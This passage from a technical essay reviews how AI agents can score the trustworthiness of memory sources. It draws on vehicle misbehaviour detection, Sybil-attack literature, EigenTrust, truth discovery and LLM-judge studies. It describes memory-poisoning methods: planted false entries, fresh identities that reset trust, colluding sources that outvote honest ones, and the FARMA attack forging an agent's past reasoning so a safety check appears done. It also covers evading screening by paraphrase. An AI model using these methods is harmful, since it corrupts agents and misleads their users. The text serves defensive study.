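Liu and colleagues encountered dilution in connected vehicles, where a compromised vehicle can report many objects correctly while hiding an oncoming car or inventing one. Their estimator, SABER, takes a pooled score for each vehicle from an earlier system, MATE. It then adds separate Beta counts for selected pairs of one vehicle and one object, so that correct reports about a parked van can't make up for a false report about the oncoming car.

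Sensors make honest mistakes all the time, so SABER first screens each pair with a cumulative sum. A report is suspicious if the vehicle omits an object it should be able to see, or reports one that matches no established object. Let p₀ be the usual rate of suspicious reports from honest vehicles and p₁ a higher rate that would be worrying. The sum S starts at zero and changes with each report:

- after a suspicious report, S rises by log(p₁/p₀);
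- after a normal report, S falls by log((1 − p₀)/(1 − p₁)), but never below zero.

With p₀ = 0.05 and p₁ = 0.5, for example, a suspicious report adds 2.30 to S and a normal one subtracts 0.64. Four normal reports therefore cancel an isolated mistake, while three suspicious reports in a row bring S to 6.9. When S passes a limit, SABER opens separate counts for the pair and adds the contradictions it found during screening, but it does not yet label the pair as malicious. Liu and colleagues set the limit using recordings without attacks, so that only a chosen fraction of those recordings would exceed it.

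SABER then compares the vehicle's reports with an estimate of whether the object exists, based only on the other vehicles' reports. It also excludes the assessed vehicle from the histories used to decide how much to believe the others. Without these exclusions, an attacker that kept reporting an imaginary car would help make the car seem real. A vehicle's overall trust cannot exceed the lowest score among its open pairs.

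The main test used 688 cases from simulated traffic scenes with three to five vehicles. Each case had ten normal frames followed by ten attack frames. The table gives the results when vehicles shared finished lists of objects and the attacker falsified one object. Detection is the share of attackers the system flagged, and false alarms are the share of honest vehicles it flagged in the same scenes.

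| Method | Hidden object: detection | False alarms | Invented object: detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATE, pooled score | 97.2% | 14.5% | 11.4% | 10.1% |
| MATE, negative bias multiplied by four | 99.8% | 31.0% | 35.6% | 32.0% |
| SABER | 90.3% | 3.5% | 100% | 5.6% |
| SABER with one pooled Beta per vehicle | 69.4% | 2.0% | 75.0% | 5.3% |
| SABER with the assessed vehicle in the reference | 5.5% | 0.6% | 0% | 0% |

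Multiplying MATE's bias towards negative evidence by four roughly tripled the detection of invented objects and also tripled the false alarms, about as expected from the formula for w. SABER detected fewer hidden objects but raised far fewer false alarms. Leaving the assessed vehicle out of its own reference seems to have mattered even more than keeping separate counts. The last two rows use SABER's threshold of 0.1, which doesn't suit the altered versions. But when Liu and colleagues chose a new threshold for each version, requiring at least 90% detection, the full method still had the fewest false alarms.

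Results varied more when the vehicles shared partly processed sensor data. SABER caught 49% to 86% of attackers trying to hide one object, depending on the attack method, with false alarms below 2%. The 49% is partly due to a weak attack, which removed the object in only 64% of attempts.

### What carries over to an agent's memory

Keeping separate counts also works well for a memory system, with topics as the categories. SABER starts each pair from the vehicle's pooled score but gives that starting score little weight. Similarly, if the README's overall score is 0.95, its entries about the database can start from Beta(1.9, 0.1), which has the same mean and a total weight of 2. The agent then stops using those entries at the fifth contradiction, even if hundreds of the README's entries on other topics have proved right. With a pooled score, 100 confirmations kept the README in use until the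 235th contradiction.

The rule that a source can't corroborate itself also applies here, provided the system identifies which other notes came from the README.

Screening is harder to transfer. In SABER's main test, the attacker falsified the same object in ten consecutive frames, and other vehicles could see the spot. A README gives the server's address only once, so a cumulative sum has no repeated evidence to add up, and that one entry can do all the harm the attacker wants. SABER caught every invented object after ten frames of attack, but only 27% after seven and 1% after five. Liu and colleagues don't promise to detect attacks that last a frame or two or that keep switching targets. Planted memory entries will often resemble these attacks more than the ten-frame one.

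Text also lacks the geometry that makes objects easy to tell apart. SABER matches two reports by how far their boxes overlap, whereas a memory system needs a model or a fixed list of categories to decide that "database host" and "where the data lives" are the same topic. An attacker whose wording can steer the labelling could give every lie a new topic with a new prior. SABER also needs other observers, but on many topics the README will be the agent's only source, so any contradiction has to come from a direct check.

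The lowest-score rule would need care as well, because it can block an honest source over two errors on one topic. Suppose the source is wrong 5% of the time and covers 100 topics, each with a Beta(1, 1) prior and two checked entries. The chance that both entries are wrong on at least one topic is 1 − (1 − 0.05²)^100, or 22%. That topic would score 0.25, and the agent would block the source on all 100. Blocking it only on the bad topic is fairer, but then an attacker can move on to the next topic. A compromise is to block only the topic and have a person review any source that is blocked on a second one.

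### New names for a blocked source

Attackers can get a fresh prior more directly by appearing under a new name. One party can control many apparent sources, called Sybil identities. It can use them all at once, for instance to fake agreement, or one after another, registering a new identity whenever the agent blocks the old one.

Bhardwaj tested SuperLocalMemory with a Beta(2, 1) prior, under which a newcomer starts at 0.67. After k contradictions of weight 1, its score is 2/(3 + k), which first drops below 0.3 at k = 4. Each new identity is therefore good for about four false entries, and 100 identities for 400, even if the agent catches every one of them afterwards. The attacker needs no good record at all. A lower prior reduces the number, at the expense of honest newcomers:

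| Prior | Starting score | Confirmations before the agent uses the source (0.3) | Contradictions needed to block it from then on | Confirmations needed to reach 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(2, 1) | 0.67 | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.50 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Beta(1, 2) | 0.33 | 0 | 1 | 17 |
| Beta(1, 9) | 0.10 | 3 | 1 | 80 |

Under Beta(1, 9), an attacker must supply three true entries for every false one, which takes little effort when true entries are easy to copy. An honest document with ten checkable outcomes a month would need eight months to reach a score of 0.9.

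Some burden of this kind is unavoidable when anyone can take a new name at any time. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models a population of such players, who meet in random pairs and can cooperate or cheat. Cooperation survives if newcomers accept bad treatment from established players until they have a record, because a cheat who changes names then has to go through that treatment again. If a fraction x of the players leaves and is replaced in each round, this arrangement achieves 1 − x/(2 − x) of the benefit of full cooperation, or about 95% when x is 0.1. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other stable arrangement does noticeably better when the population is large and players occasionally make mistakes.

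The model applies only partly to memory. Its players weigh future benefits against present ones, whereas an attacker who needs a single success may not care what happens to the name afterwards. In memory, the dues also fall on the user rather than the source. If an agent ignores a README, the developer is left with an assistant that hasn't learned which database to use.

Another remedy is to charge newcomers a registration fee. The system can then trust them at once, but Friedman and Resnick found that a fee shuts out some honest players. In their example, a given sum matters a hundred times more to poor players than to rich ones, so a fee large enough to deter a rich cheat keeps poor players out. The operator of a marketplace for agent tools could demand a deposit from each tool's maker, but would face the same trade-off. Nobody can charge publishers of public web pages for being read.

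Instead of charging money for each identity, a system can require each one to prove that it has its own resources, for example by solving a computational puzzle. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) considers this defense and shows that an attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can still pass as ρ participants. If the identities are not all tested at the same time, the attacker can use one computer to pass the test for any number of them. Letting accepted identities vouch for new ones also fails, because if q vouchers are enough, an attacker who gets q identities accepted can admit as many more as they want. Douceur concludes that, without a central authority, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions.

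The remaining remedy is authentication by a central authority, which *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes as the most commonly cited. It takes a lot of work, because somebody must ensure that each party gets exactly one identity, which in practice means manual or in-person checks, and must find and revoke stolen identities. Cryptographic signatures alone aren't enough, because they can show that the same party has returned but not that two signatures belong to different parties. Friedman and Resnick proposed that an intermediary issue each person one permanent pseudonym per community, using a form of encryption that hides from the intermediary which pseudonym went to whom. In their model, this restores nearly full cooperation without revealing anyone's name.

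How easily a source can escape its score depends on who issues the identities that the memory system scores. A company can issue one login to each of its own agents and tools, so their scores are hard to escape. On the open web, domain registrars come closest to being such an authority. If the system scores individual web addresses, an attacker gets a new identity with every new page. If it scores whole domains, the attacker must register a new domain for each identity, but everyone with pages on a shared site gets the same score. Scoring the smallest unit protects best against dilution but leaves the system most exposed to Sybil identities. A system facing both problems should probably keep scores at two levels, with new pages and topics inheriting a low score from their domain.

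### Starting from sources the developer already trusts

EigenTrust avoids giving strangers any initial credit. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003), in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, designed it for file-sharing networks in which some participants, or peers, supplied fake files. Each peer subtracts its bad downloads from its good ones for every other peer, sets negative results to zero, and scales the rest so that they add up to 1. The algorithm then repeats this calculation until the scores settle:

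new score of i = (1 − a) × Σⱼ (score of j × share of j's trust that goes to i) + a × pᵢ

The constant a lies between 0 and 1. The values pᵢ add up to 1 and are positive only for a few peers that the operator trusts in advance, such as the network's designers. Trust therefore starts with these peers and spreads to those they have had good experiences with. If a thousand Sybil identities praise only one another and nobody else trusts them, their combined score is multiplied by 1 − a at every step and tends to zero.

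Newcomers also start at zero, and would stay there if peers always downloaded from the peer with the highest score. Kamvar and colleagues therefore reserved a 10% chance of selection for peers with a score of zero, which they found to be a fair balance between letting newcomers prove themselves and letting malicious peers in. A crowd of Sybil identities could still take most of those chances from honest newcomers. In a simulation with 63 good peers, three of them trusted in advance, fake files stayed at around 10% of downloads even when independent malicious peers made up 70% of the network. Most of those fake files came from good peers who shared them by mistake.

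An agent's developer could start from the user's own statements and the live configuration files, and let trust spread to the documents that these confirm. But documents don't rate one another, so the developer would have to construct the ratings from links, citations or checks. EigenTrust's scores are also only relative, so they can't show whether the best source is reliable, and a threshold such as 0.3 has no meaning. A score of zero can mean either a bad record or no record. The scores also depend on the starting set, and Kamvar and colleagues stress that the peers trusted in advance must not include any member of a malicious group. An attacker who gains control of a configuration file in the starting set would receive fresh trust at every step of the calculation.

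## Deciding what counts as agreement

Every calculation so far assumes that the agent knows whether an entry turned out right, but usually nobody tells it. It has to treat some event as a confirmation or a contradiction instead, so an attacker who can produce confirmations can raise α as far as they like.

### Four kinds of evidence

Suppose the project has switched to MySQL, and its migration notes record the change. The agent can compare this entry with its existing memory or with other documents, ask a language model whether it seems right, or test it by connecting to the database. The table shows what each method would record for this true entry and for a false server address that an attacker has planted in three documents.

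| Evidence | True entry: the project has moved to MySQL | False server address in three planted documents | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing memory | Contradiction, because memory still holds the PostgreSQL entry | Contradiction if memory holds the real address; if not, the first copy gets in and confirms the other two | Almost none |
| Other sources | Contradiction until most documents have caught up | Confirmation if fewer than three honest documents give the real address | Finding and comparing documents |
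| A language model's judgement | Depends on how plausible the entry looks | Depends on how plausible the entry looks | At least one model call per entry |
| Outcome in the world | Confirmation | Contradiction, provided the check tests who runs the server | A connection, a test run or a question to the user |

*The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn, 2019) distinguishes two ways to update trust in a source. Outcome-based updating scores the source against what eventually happened, and Beta-Binomial counting is a standard way to do it. Belief-based updating scores the source against what the agent currently believes. An agent that uses Beta-Binomial counting but checks new entries against its own memory is therefore putting belief-based evidence into an outcome-based formula.

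Outcome-based updating treats the final outcome as perfectly reliable, which von Sydow and colleagues concede is an idealisation. They point out that nobody observes a pregnancy directly, only a belly or, later, a baby. Likewise, a successful connection shows only that some database answers at an address, and a server run by the attacker would pass that test. To confirm that the database belongs to the company, the agent would have to check something the attacker can't supply, such as a certificate that the company issued.

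The migration notes show a different failure, in which the honest source loses trust because it reports a change first. If the notes start at Beta(1, 1) and report a new database and a new server, both facts contradict memory and the notes' score falls to 0.25, below the blocking threshold of 0.3. Meanwhile, the outdated README gains a confirmation each time the agent rereads it. A forgetting factor makes this worse because it gives the most weight to the latest verdicts, which are the wrong ones. It's safer to treat a mismatch with memory as a reason to check, and to leave both counts unchanged until the check is done.

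### Three colluders against two honest sources

Comparing sources with one another can also reward those that give false answers, though it looks safer than comparing them with memory. Suppose five sources all start at Beta(1, 1) and each answers one yes-or-no question per round. Two answer truthfully, and the other three collude and always give the false answer. The agent takes the majority's answer as correct, so each round it records a confirmation for each colluding source and a contradiction for each truthful one.

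After one round, the colluders score 0.67 and the honest sources 0.33. After two rounds, the honest sources fall to 0.25 and the agent blocks them. If it keeps scoring them, after ten rounds each colluder has Beta(11, 1), a score of 0.92, and each honest source has Beta(1, 11), a score of 0.08. Weighting the votes by trust then increases the colluders' advantage from the original 3 to 2 to a combined weight of 2.75 against 0.17.

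A good record doesn't protect the honest sources either. If all five sources had first agreed on 20 true answers, each would have had a trust score of 21/22, or 0.95, when the collusion began. Ten rounds of collusion would then have raised the colluders' scores to 0.97 and lowered the honest sources' scores to 0.66. One person with three Sybil identities can do this, and on many topics that person would have only one or two honest sources to outvote.

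Now let the agent check v of the ten rounds against the world and give each checked outcome a weight of W. The honest sources gain Wv confirmations and 10 − v contradictions, and the colluders the reverse, so the honest sources come out ahead only if

Wv > 10 − v

With a single checked round, W must exceed 9. If the agent instead ignores the nine unchecked rounds, that single check correctly ranks the honest sources (0.67) above the colluders (0.33), so counting unchecked agreement was worse than ignoring it.

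### When the majority is right

The classic argument for trusting a majority is the Condorcet jury theorem. As Karge sets it out, if voters choose between two options, decide independently and are each more likely than not to be right, the majority is more likely to be right in a larger group, and its probability of being right approaches 1 as the group grows. Five independent sources that are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority 84% of the time. The voters don't need to be equally reliable, and in large groups an average reliability above 0.5 is enough. The circular case violates both the reliability and independence conditions, since the average reliability is 0.4 and the colluders always make the same errors.

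Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to go beyond counting heads. They wanted to know how often different observers make mistakes in a patient's record when nobody knows the true answer. Their algorithm alternates between two steps, which Toloka describes in the documentation of its data-labelling software:

1. Using the current estimates of each observer's errors, calculate how probable each possible answer to each question is.
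2. Using those probabilities, estimate again how often each observer gives each answer when a particular answer is true.

The steps repeat until the estimates settle. An observer who often disagrees with reliable observers gets a high estimated error rate. An observer who consistently gives the opposite of the truth is still useful, because the algorithm can reverse their answers. This works if the observers' errors are independent given the true answer.

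In the circular case, the algorithm can't identify the liars because two explanations fit the ten rounds equally well. Either the three colluders are always right and the other two sources always wrong, or the reverse. If the algorithm starts from the majority's answers, as is common, it settles on the wrong explanation. Breaking the tie requires outside information, such as a checked answer or good reason to believe that most sources are honest.

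Researchers have studied how well such methods resist sabotage in crowdsourcing, where many paid workers label the same data. *A Permutation-based Model for Crowd Labeling* (2016) proves that one estimator makes no errors under Dawid and Skene's model, even with adversarial workers, if the crowd's collective accuracy is high enough. In the simulations of *Confident in the Crowd* (2021), which mixed up to 40 saboteurs with 40 ordinary workers and five experts, Bayesian inference kept its accuracy until saboteurs made up about 35% of the pool. A weighted majority vote did worst of the five methods, falling below an unweighted vote when saboteurs reached about 30%.

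How much damage saboteurs do depends as much on their coordination as on their number. In *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion* (2020), saboteurs did more damage the more their answers depended on one another, while independent saboteurs behaved like unskilled workers, whom ordinary methods can handle. Coordination can also reveal them. In *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, Traganitis and Giannakis (2021) find adversaries by analysing how pairs of workers' answers vary together.

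### Telling a copy from a confirmation

Database researchers call the same problem truth discovery. The field combines conflicting information by estimating how reliable each source is (Li, Gao and colleagues, *A Survey on Truth Discovery*, 2015). Bayesian methods, such as the one in *A Bayesian Approach to Discovering Truth from Conflicting Sources for Data Integration* (2012), jointly infer which claims are true and the quality of the sources. On the web, the independence assumption fails even without an attacker, because sites copy from one another.

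*Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) gives an example with the same numbers as the circular case. Five sources list the employers of five computer scientists. Only one source is right about all five, and two sources copied a third, adding some errors of their own. A majority vote gives the wrong employer for three of the five scientists.

Their method rests on the observation that a question has one true answer but many false ones. Two good sources will often share true answers, but independent sources rarely make the same mistake. Let ε be the probability that a source errs when it works independently, n the number of possible false answers, and c the share of a copier's answers that it copies. Each answer that two sources have in common, or don't, then multiplies the odds that one copies the other:

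- the same true answer: c/(1 − ε) + 1 − c
- the same false answer: cn/ε + 1 − c
- different answers: 1 − c

With ε = 0.2, n = 100 and c = 0.8, the factors are 1.2, about 400 and 0.2. If the prior probability of copying is 20%, ten shared true answers raise it to only 61%, whereas one shared false answer raises it to 99%. The algorithm then counts a copied answer as 1 − c = 0.2 of a vote, so the three colluders would have 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4 votes and lose to the two honest sources, which would have 2.

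That fix depends on knowing which answers are false. An agent that started by believing the majority would treat the honest pair's shared answers as false and conclude that the pair were the copiers. Dong and colleagues handle this circularity by alternating between estimating the truth and estimating who copies whom, but their method needs enough independent sources to work.

They also state that plain voting works if sources are independent and equally accurate, and false answers are equally likely. The most popular answer is then the most probable one as long as the sources' error rate ε is below n/(n + 1), where n is the number of possible false answers. With 100 possible false answers, sources could be wrong 98% of the time and the vote would still favour the truth, because their errors would be spread across many answers. With a yes-or-no question, sources must be right more than half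 the time.

The main real-world test used 24,364 listings from 877 online bookstores, which often disagreed about who had written a book. Dong and colleagues checked the results against the covers of 100 books. A plain vote was right for 71% of them. Weighting stores by estimated accuracy raised this to 79%, detecting copies without such weights raised it to 83%, and doing both raised it to 87%. In simulations where most sources were copiers, however, weighting by accuracy without detecting copies did worse than the plain vote, and a trust-weighted memory that ignores copying faces the same problem.

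Copy detection also stopped some deliberate falsification. Against 25 ordinary sources, even 1,000 falsifiers who copied everything from one another couldn't change any answers. But four falsifiers could change one answer if they were accurate about everything else and supplied a fifth of their answers independently. Changing five answers took more than 700 such falsifiers. The method is therefore weakest against someone who wants to plant one lie, which is the usual aim in memory poisoning.

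The method is harder to apply to an agent's memory than to bookstore listings. A bookstore lists dozens of books, but a README and a wiki may have only a few checkable facts in common. The method can also mistake shared stale facts for copying, since two documents written before the migration will give the same outdated server address even if neither copied the other. When a question has only two plausible false answers, the factor for a shared error falls from 400 to about 8. Dong and colleagues consider only facts that rarely change, so their method doesn't help a source that is first to report a change. The method is also slow, taking about three minutes for their full bookstore calculation, compared with 0.2 seconds for a plain vote. Li, Dong and colleagues report in *Scaling up Copy Detection* that the slowdown is usually one to two orders of magnitude.

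### When updating trust makes beliefs worse

Philosophers have studied an agent that has only one source and can't check its reports against outcomes. In Erik Olsson's model, the agent uses each report to update both its belief that a claim is true and a distribution (often a Beta) over the source's reliability. A report that fits the agent's belief raises its trust in the source, and an unexpected one lowers it. Merdes, Von Sydow and Hahn (2020) compared this model with the other prominent one, by Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, and found surprising similarities in how they behave.

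If P is the agent's belief and E its average trust, then after the source has denied the claim, the new belief is

(1 − E)P / [(1 − E)P + E(1 − P)]

At the same time, the agent multiplies the height of the trust curve at each reliability x by x(1 − P) + (1 − x)P, then rescales the curve.

Suppose the agent is 90% sure that the project uses PostgreSQL, and its trust in the migration notes starts at Beta(2, 1), an average of 0.67. Three separate entries in the notes contradict the PostgreSQL claim.

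| Denials so far | Trust in the notes | Belief in PostgreSQL, trust updated | Belief in PostgreSQL, trust fixed at 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.53 |

The third denial makes the agent more confident in PostgreSQL. Its trust in the notes has fallen below 0.5, so it now treats them as more likely wrong than right and counts their denials as support. An agent with fixed trust would be close to changing its mind by now. An agent that used a Beta score only to block sources wouldn't count the denials as support, but it would ignore them.

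Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018), in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, tested such strategies in simulation. They found conditions in which an agent reaches accurate beliefs despite misjudging its evidence, and others in which no strategy helps. In their runs with ten pieces of evidence, agents that updated their trust in Olsson's way did about as well as agents that kept it fixed. The updating agents did slightly worse when the source was much better than chance, but slightly better when they started with some correct knowledge about the claim.

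Communication makes the effect stronger. Von Sydow and colleagues ran 50-step simulations of networks of 50 agents assessing a claim that was always true. Agents that talked to one another and updated their trust approached the truth fastest at first. When the evidence was right only 66% of the time, agents with fixed trust later overtook them, because some of the updating networks had split into lasting camps, each treating the other's reports as evidence for its own view. No agent in the simulation had a motive to deceive, but the same process would help an attacker who gets an entry in early.

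### Asking a language model

A developer can have a language model read the entry and judge whether it is probably true. This may work well for general knowledge. But the model has no independent way to check a fact like a project's server address, so it can judge only whether the entry looks plausible, and an attacker can write a false entry that does.

Adding more models brings back the problem of copied votes in another form. If N judges are each right with probability p, and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, the variance of their average verdict, as *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives it, is

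p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The average of N judges' scores, with an average correlation of ρ between judges, has the same variance as the average of N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent judges' scores. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten language-model judges, which makes the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Adding more judges at that correlation could never make the panel equivalent to more than about 4.8 (1/0.21). *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine had only about 2.2 effective votes, and that no weighting scheme could raise the number to three.

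Using better models doesn't remove the correlation between their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between accurate models and between models from the same developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model gave the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) had three models label the mistakes that pupils made in mathematics tutoring. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.76 to 0.78 between the models, but 0.52 to 0.60 between the models and the human consensus.

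*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) is a good counterexample. It has models from different families each solve a reasoning problem without seeing the others' work, then selects the most common answer. This can outperform models specially trained to check answers, because models with uncorrelated mistakes tend to give different wrong answers. The method suits memory entries that a model can check by reasoning, such as a stored calculation, but most facts about a user or a project can't be checked that way.

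### Comparing memories with one another

*A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies consensus directly to an agent's memory. For each request, the system retrieves related memories, four by default. A language model explains what each memory implies for the request, and the system reduces each explanation to a chain of concepts. It discards any memory whose chain differs too much from the rest. It stores the rejected chains as "lessons", and the agent reconsiders any plan that resembles one.

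An entry such as "always prioritise urgent-looking emails" can look harmless alone and do harm only when a phishing email arrives, and comparing what memories imply for the request can expose it. Wei and colleagues assume that most of the memory is benign and that attackers can add only a few records. Their results under that assumption cover two language models and, for the direct attacks, two retrieval systems:

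| Test | Attack success, no defence | With A-MemGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Health records, agent retrieves the poison | 100% | 0–2% |
| Health records, attack succeeds in the end | 100% | 6–36% |
| Question answering, attack succeeds in the end | 28–54% | 18–43% |
| Poison planted through ordinary queries | 66–67% | 23–26% |

The advertised reduction of over 95% matches the first row. The defence also protects the end result, which matters more to the user, but much less evenly. On harmless health-record tasks, the change in accuracy ranged from +1 to −12 points, while harmless question answering improved in three of four set-ups. Retrieving more memories strengthened the consensus. In one health-record set-up, retrieving eight memories instead of two cut the final success rate from 42% to 4%.

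An attacker needs to outnumber the honest entries only among the few that the system retrieves for one request, not in the whole store. Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, exploit this with an attack called FARMA, which assumes that the attacker can write to the agent's memory. FARMA plants false records of the agent's own past reasoning, in which a required safety check has already taken place, and then adds entries that cite the earlier ones as precedent. The forged entries then form the consensus, which makes an honest entry the outlier.

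On an agent that imports health records, FARMA succeeded in all 50 trials with each of three models, and A-MemGuard made no difference. A-MemGuard helped slightly on other tasks, reducing FARMA's success rate from 52% to 46% on question answering and from 48% to 38% on shopping. Karamchandani and colleagues attribute the lower rates on those tasks to other evidence in the prompt, such as retrieved passages or product listings, that competed with the false memories.

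Basing trust scores on agreement with memory would make the attack even easier. A new source that added ten mutually consistent entries would gain nine confirmations, raising its score from 0.5 to 0.91 before anyone had checked any of the entries.

Karamchandani and colleagues' own defence, SENTINEL, screens entries before they reach memory. Its main component checks for signs of forged reasoning, such as a claim of perfect results over many runs, or a claim of more earlier runs than the store contains. The second check compares the entry with a fact rather than with other claims. SENTINEL reduced FARMA's success rate to 0% on health records and shopping and 6% on question answering. It rejected none of 326 harmless records, which is still compatible with a true false-rejection rate of nearly 1%. But some of the signs came from FARMA's templates, and when the attacker knew the patterns and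 paraphrased to avoid them, the component gave no significant protection.

### Learning from verified outcomes

*BaRe-Mem* (Feng, Huang and Poria, 2026) uses correctness instead of agreement. A central language model can consult six other models as advisers, and the system updates its estimate of each adviser's reliability only after it receives feedback on whether the adviser's answer was correct.

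BaRe-Mem uses a Bayesian linear regression instead of one pair of counts per adviser. It records a correct answer as +1 and a wrong one as −1, and predicts this number from the adviser's identity and the central model's internal representations of the question and the answer. An adviser can therefore rate highly on arithmetic and poorly on common sense without anyone defining those topics. If the prediction is μ with variance v, the estimated reliability is Φ(μ/√(1 + v)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With no evidence, the estimate is 0.5.

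The estimates do two jobs. They reduce the attention that the central model pays to each adviser relative to the best one, and they help decide whether to consult anybody. Let κ be the estimated probability that the central model would be right alone, T the reliability of the best adviser, ρ the model's accuracy when it has trustworthy advice, and δ the accuracy it loses to bad advice. The expected accuracy with advice is

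Tρ + (1 − T)(κ − δ)

and the model consults only if this is at least κ. When ρ > κ and δ > 0, that means T must reach δ/(ρ + δ − κ). With κ = 0.7, ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.2, for example, the best adviser must be at least 50% reliable. A central model with κ = 0.8 would require 67%.

Feng and colleagues tested this by replacing a share of the advisers' answers with fluent but wrong ones. The table shows Qwen3-14B's accuracy on the harder of two groups of tasks, which covered common sense, general knowledge, science, reasoning and language understanding.

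| Method | 0% replaced | 50% replaced | 100% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central model alone | 66.5% | 66.5% | 66.5% |
| Unweighted advice | 69.8% | 60.4% | 50.6% |
| Majority vote of advisers | 64.1% | 24.5% | 1.2% |
| Advice weighted by reliability, always consulted | 75.6% | 69.5% | 54.7% |
| BaRe-Mem | 76.1% | 71.6% | 68.6% |
| Share of questions on which BaRe-Mem consulted | 90% | 76% | 21% |

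Weighting the advisers helped a great deal while some were still good. When all were bad, it recovered only about four points, because relative weights can't be used to reject every adviser at once. Most of the protection came from the option to ignore everyone. Feng and colleagues found the same pattern in all six central models they tried, and BaRe-Mem scored 1.5 to 2.8 points above the model alone when every adviser was corrupted. Corrupted advice did less harm on the easier tasks, where Qwen3-14B scored 73.2% with fully corrupted, unweighted advice and 72.9% alone.

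A Beta score with a fixed threshold can also reject every source, but it doesn't take the question into account. A second experiment gives some idea of how much that matters. A lead model assigned 6,404 sub-tasks to workers, choosing them either by BaRe-Mem or by their past number of successes. When the workers' reports were checked exactly, BaRe-Mem completed 52% to 55% of the full tasks, depending on the lead model. That was 1.8 to 4.9 percentage points more than with success counts, and 9 to 11 points more than when the lead model chose workers unaided. Success counts therefore achieved more than half of BaRe-Mem's gain over unaided choice. No workers were under attack, so the experiment doesn't show how the two methods compare under poisoning.

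BaRe-Mem overrates advisers that are almost always wrong, estimating their reliability at around 0.2, whereas a Beta score would approach zero. Like plain counting, it ignores the order of outcomes, so it has no defence against a sleeper source. The tests didn't include one, since the share of corrupted answers stayed constant during each test. BaRe-Mem also needs access to the central model's internal representations and attention, which developers who use a model through a commercial interface generally don't have.

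### The supply of verified outcomes

In every routing experiment, Feng and colleagues afterwards wrote to memory whether each worker's answer was actually correct. They did this even in the experiments where nobody checked the workers' reports before accepting them. An agent in use has no such answer key. *Truth Discovery Algorithms* (2014) notes that even researchers often can't get complete ground truth, and that their reference answers generally cover less than 10% of a dataset.

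BaRe-Mem improved clearly even when it was given the outcomes of less than 1% of the questions, or about 170. Each question provided a verdict on all six advisers and the central model, making nearly 1,200 verdicts in total. At the ten checks a day assumed earlier for a memory system, collecting that many would take four months. A Beta score would need fewer because it has far fewer quantities to estimate, but it would also show less about where each source is weak.

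Outcomes also exist only for entries that somebody can check. Suppose the README supplies 20 checkable facts, all true, and five false statements about a user's preferences that the agent cannot test. The README's score is 21/22, or 0.95, although a fifth of its entries are false. An attacker who understands this will put false statements in entries that the agent cannot test. The score should therefore apply only to the kinds of entry that produced it, and untestable entries need another safeguard, such as asking the user before acting on them.

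When only a few checks are possible, it makes sense to use many of them on entries where sources disagree, since those reveal the most about which sources are wrong. But a score based only on disputed entries doesn't estimate a source's overall reliability, and colluding sources that no other source contradicts are never checked. Some checks should therefore be of randomly chosen entries, including those on which every source agrees.

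## Using a source's score to weigh an entry

A source's score has no effect on an entry until the memory system uses it. The system can refuse new entries from a distrusted source, hide or demote its stored entries, give its claims less weight when sources disagree, or let its entries fade sooner. The table compares how these uses affect a false entry that was stored while its source still had a good score. Every row but the first assumes that the system looks up the source's current score.

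| Use of the score | Effect on the stored false entry once the score falls | What an honest source with a low score loses |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking writes | None | All its new entries |
| Blocking at retrieval | The model no longer sees it | All its entries, old and new |
| Ranking at retrieval | It needs a closer match to the request to reach the model | Entries that compete with similar ones from trusted sources |
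| Weighting a belief | It counts for less against conflicting claims | Corrections to established beliefs |
| Faster forgetting | It fades over days or weeks | Entries that the agent rarely uses |

### Blocking, ranking and forgetting

Bhardwaj's SuperLocalMemory blocks further writes from an agent once its trust score falls below 0.3. But false entries that a sleeper source supplied earlier can still reach the model for as long as they stay in memory.

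A block at retrieval covers those as well. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tested a strict version, which withheld every document missing from a list of registered files. LightRAG retrieves passages from documents, along with descriptions of things and relationships that a model has extracted from them. The filter was the most effective defence in the study and stopped every poisoned passage, but some poison still got through in the extracted descriptions. The filter also treats a genuine new amendment the same way as a poisoned document if neither is registered, and amendments are what people who look up regulations most need. When the researchers added a genuine but unregistered amendment, its wording still reached the model in 14 of 16 cases, always through the descriptions. A memory system that blocks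 a source therefore has to block the summaries it made from that source too.

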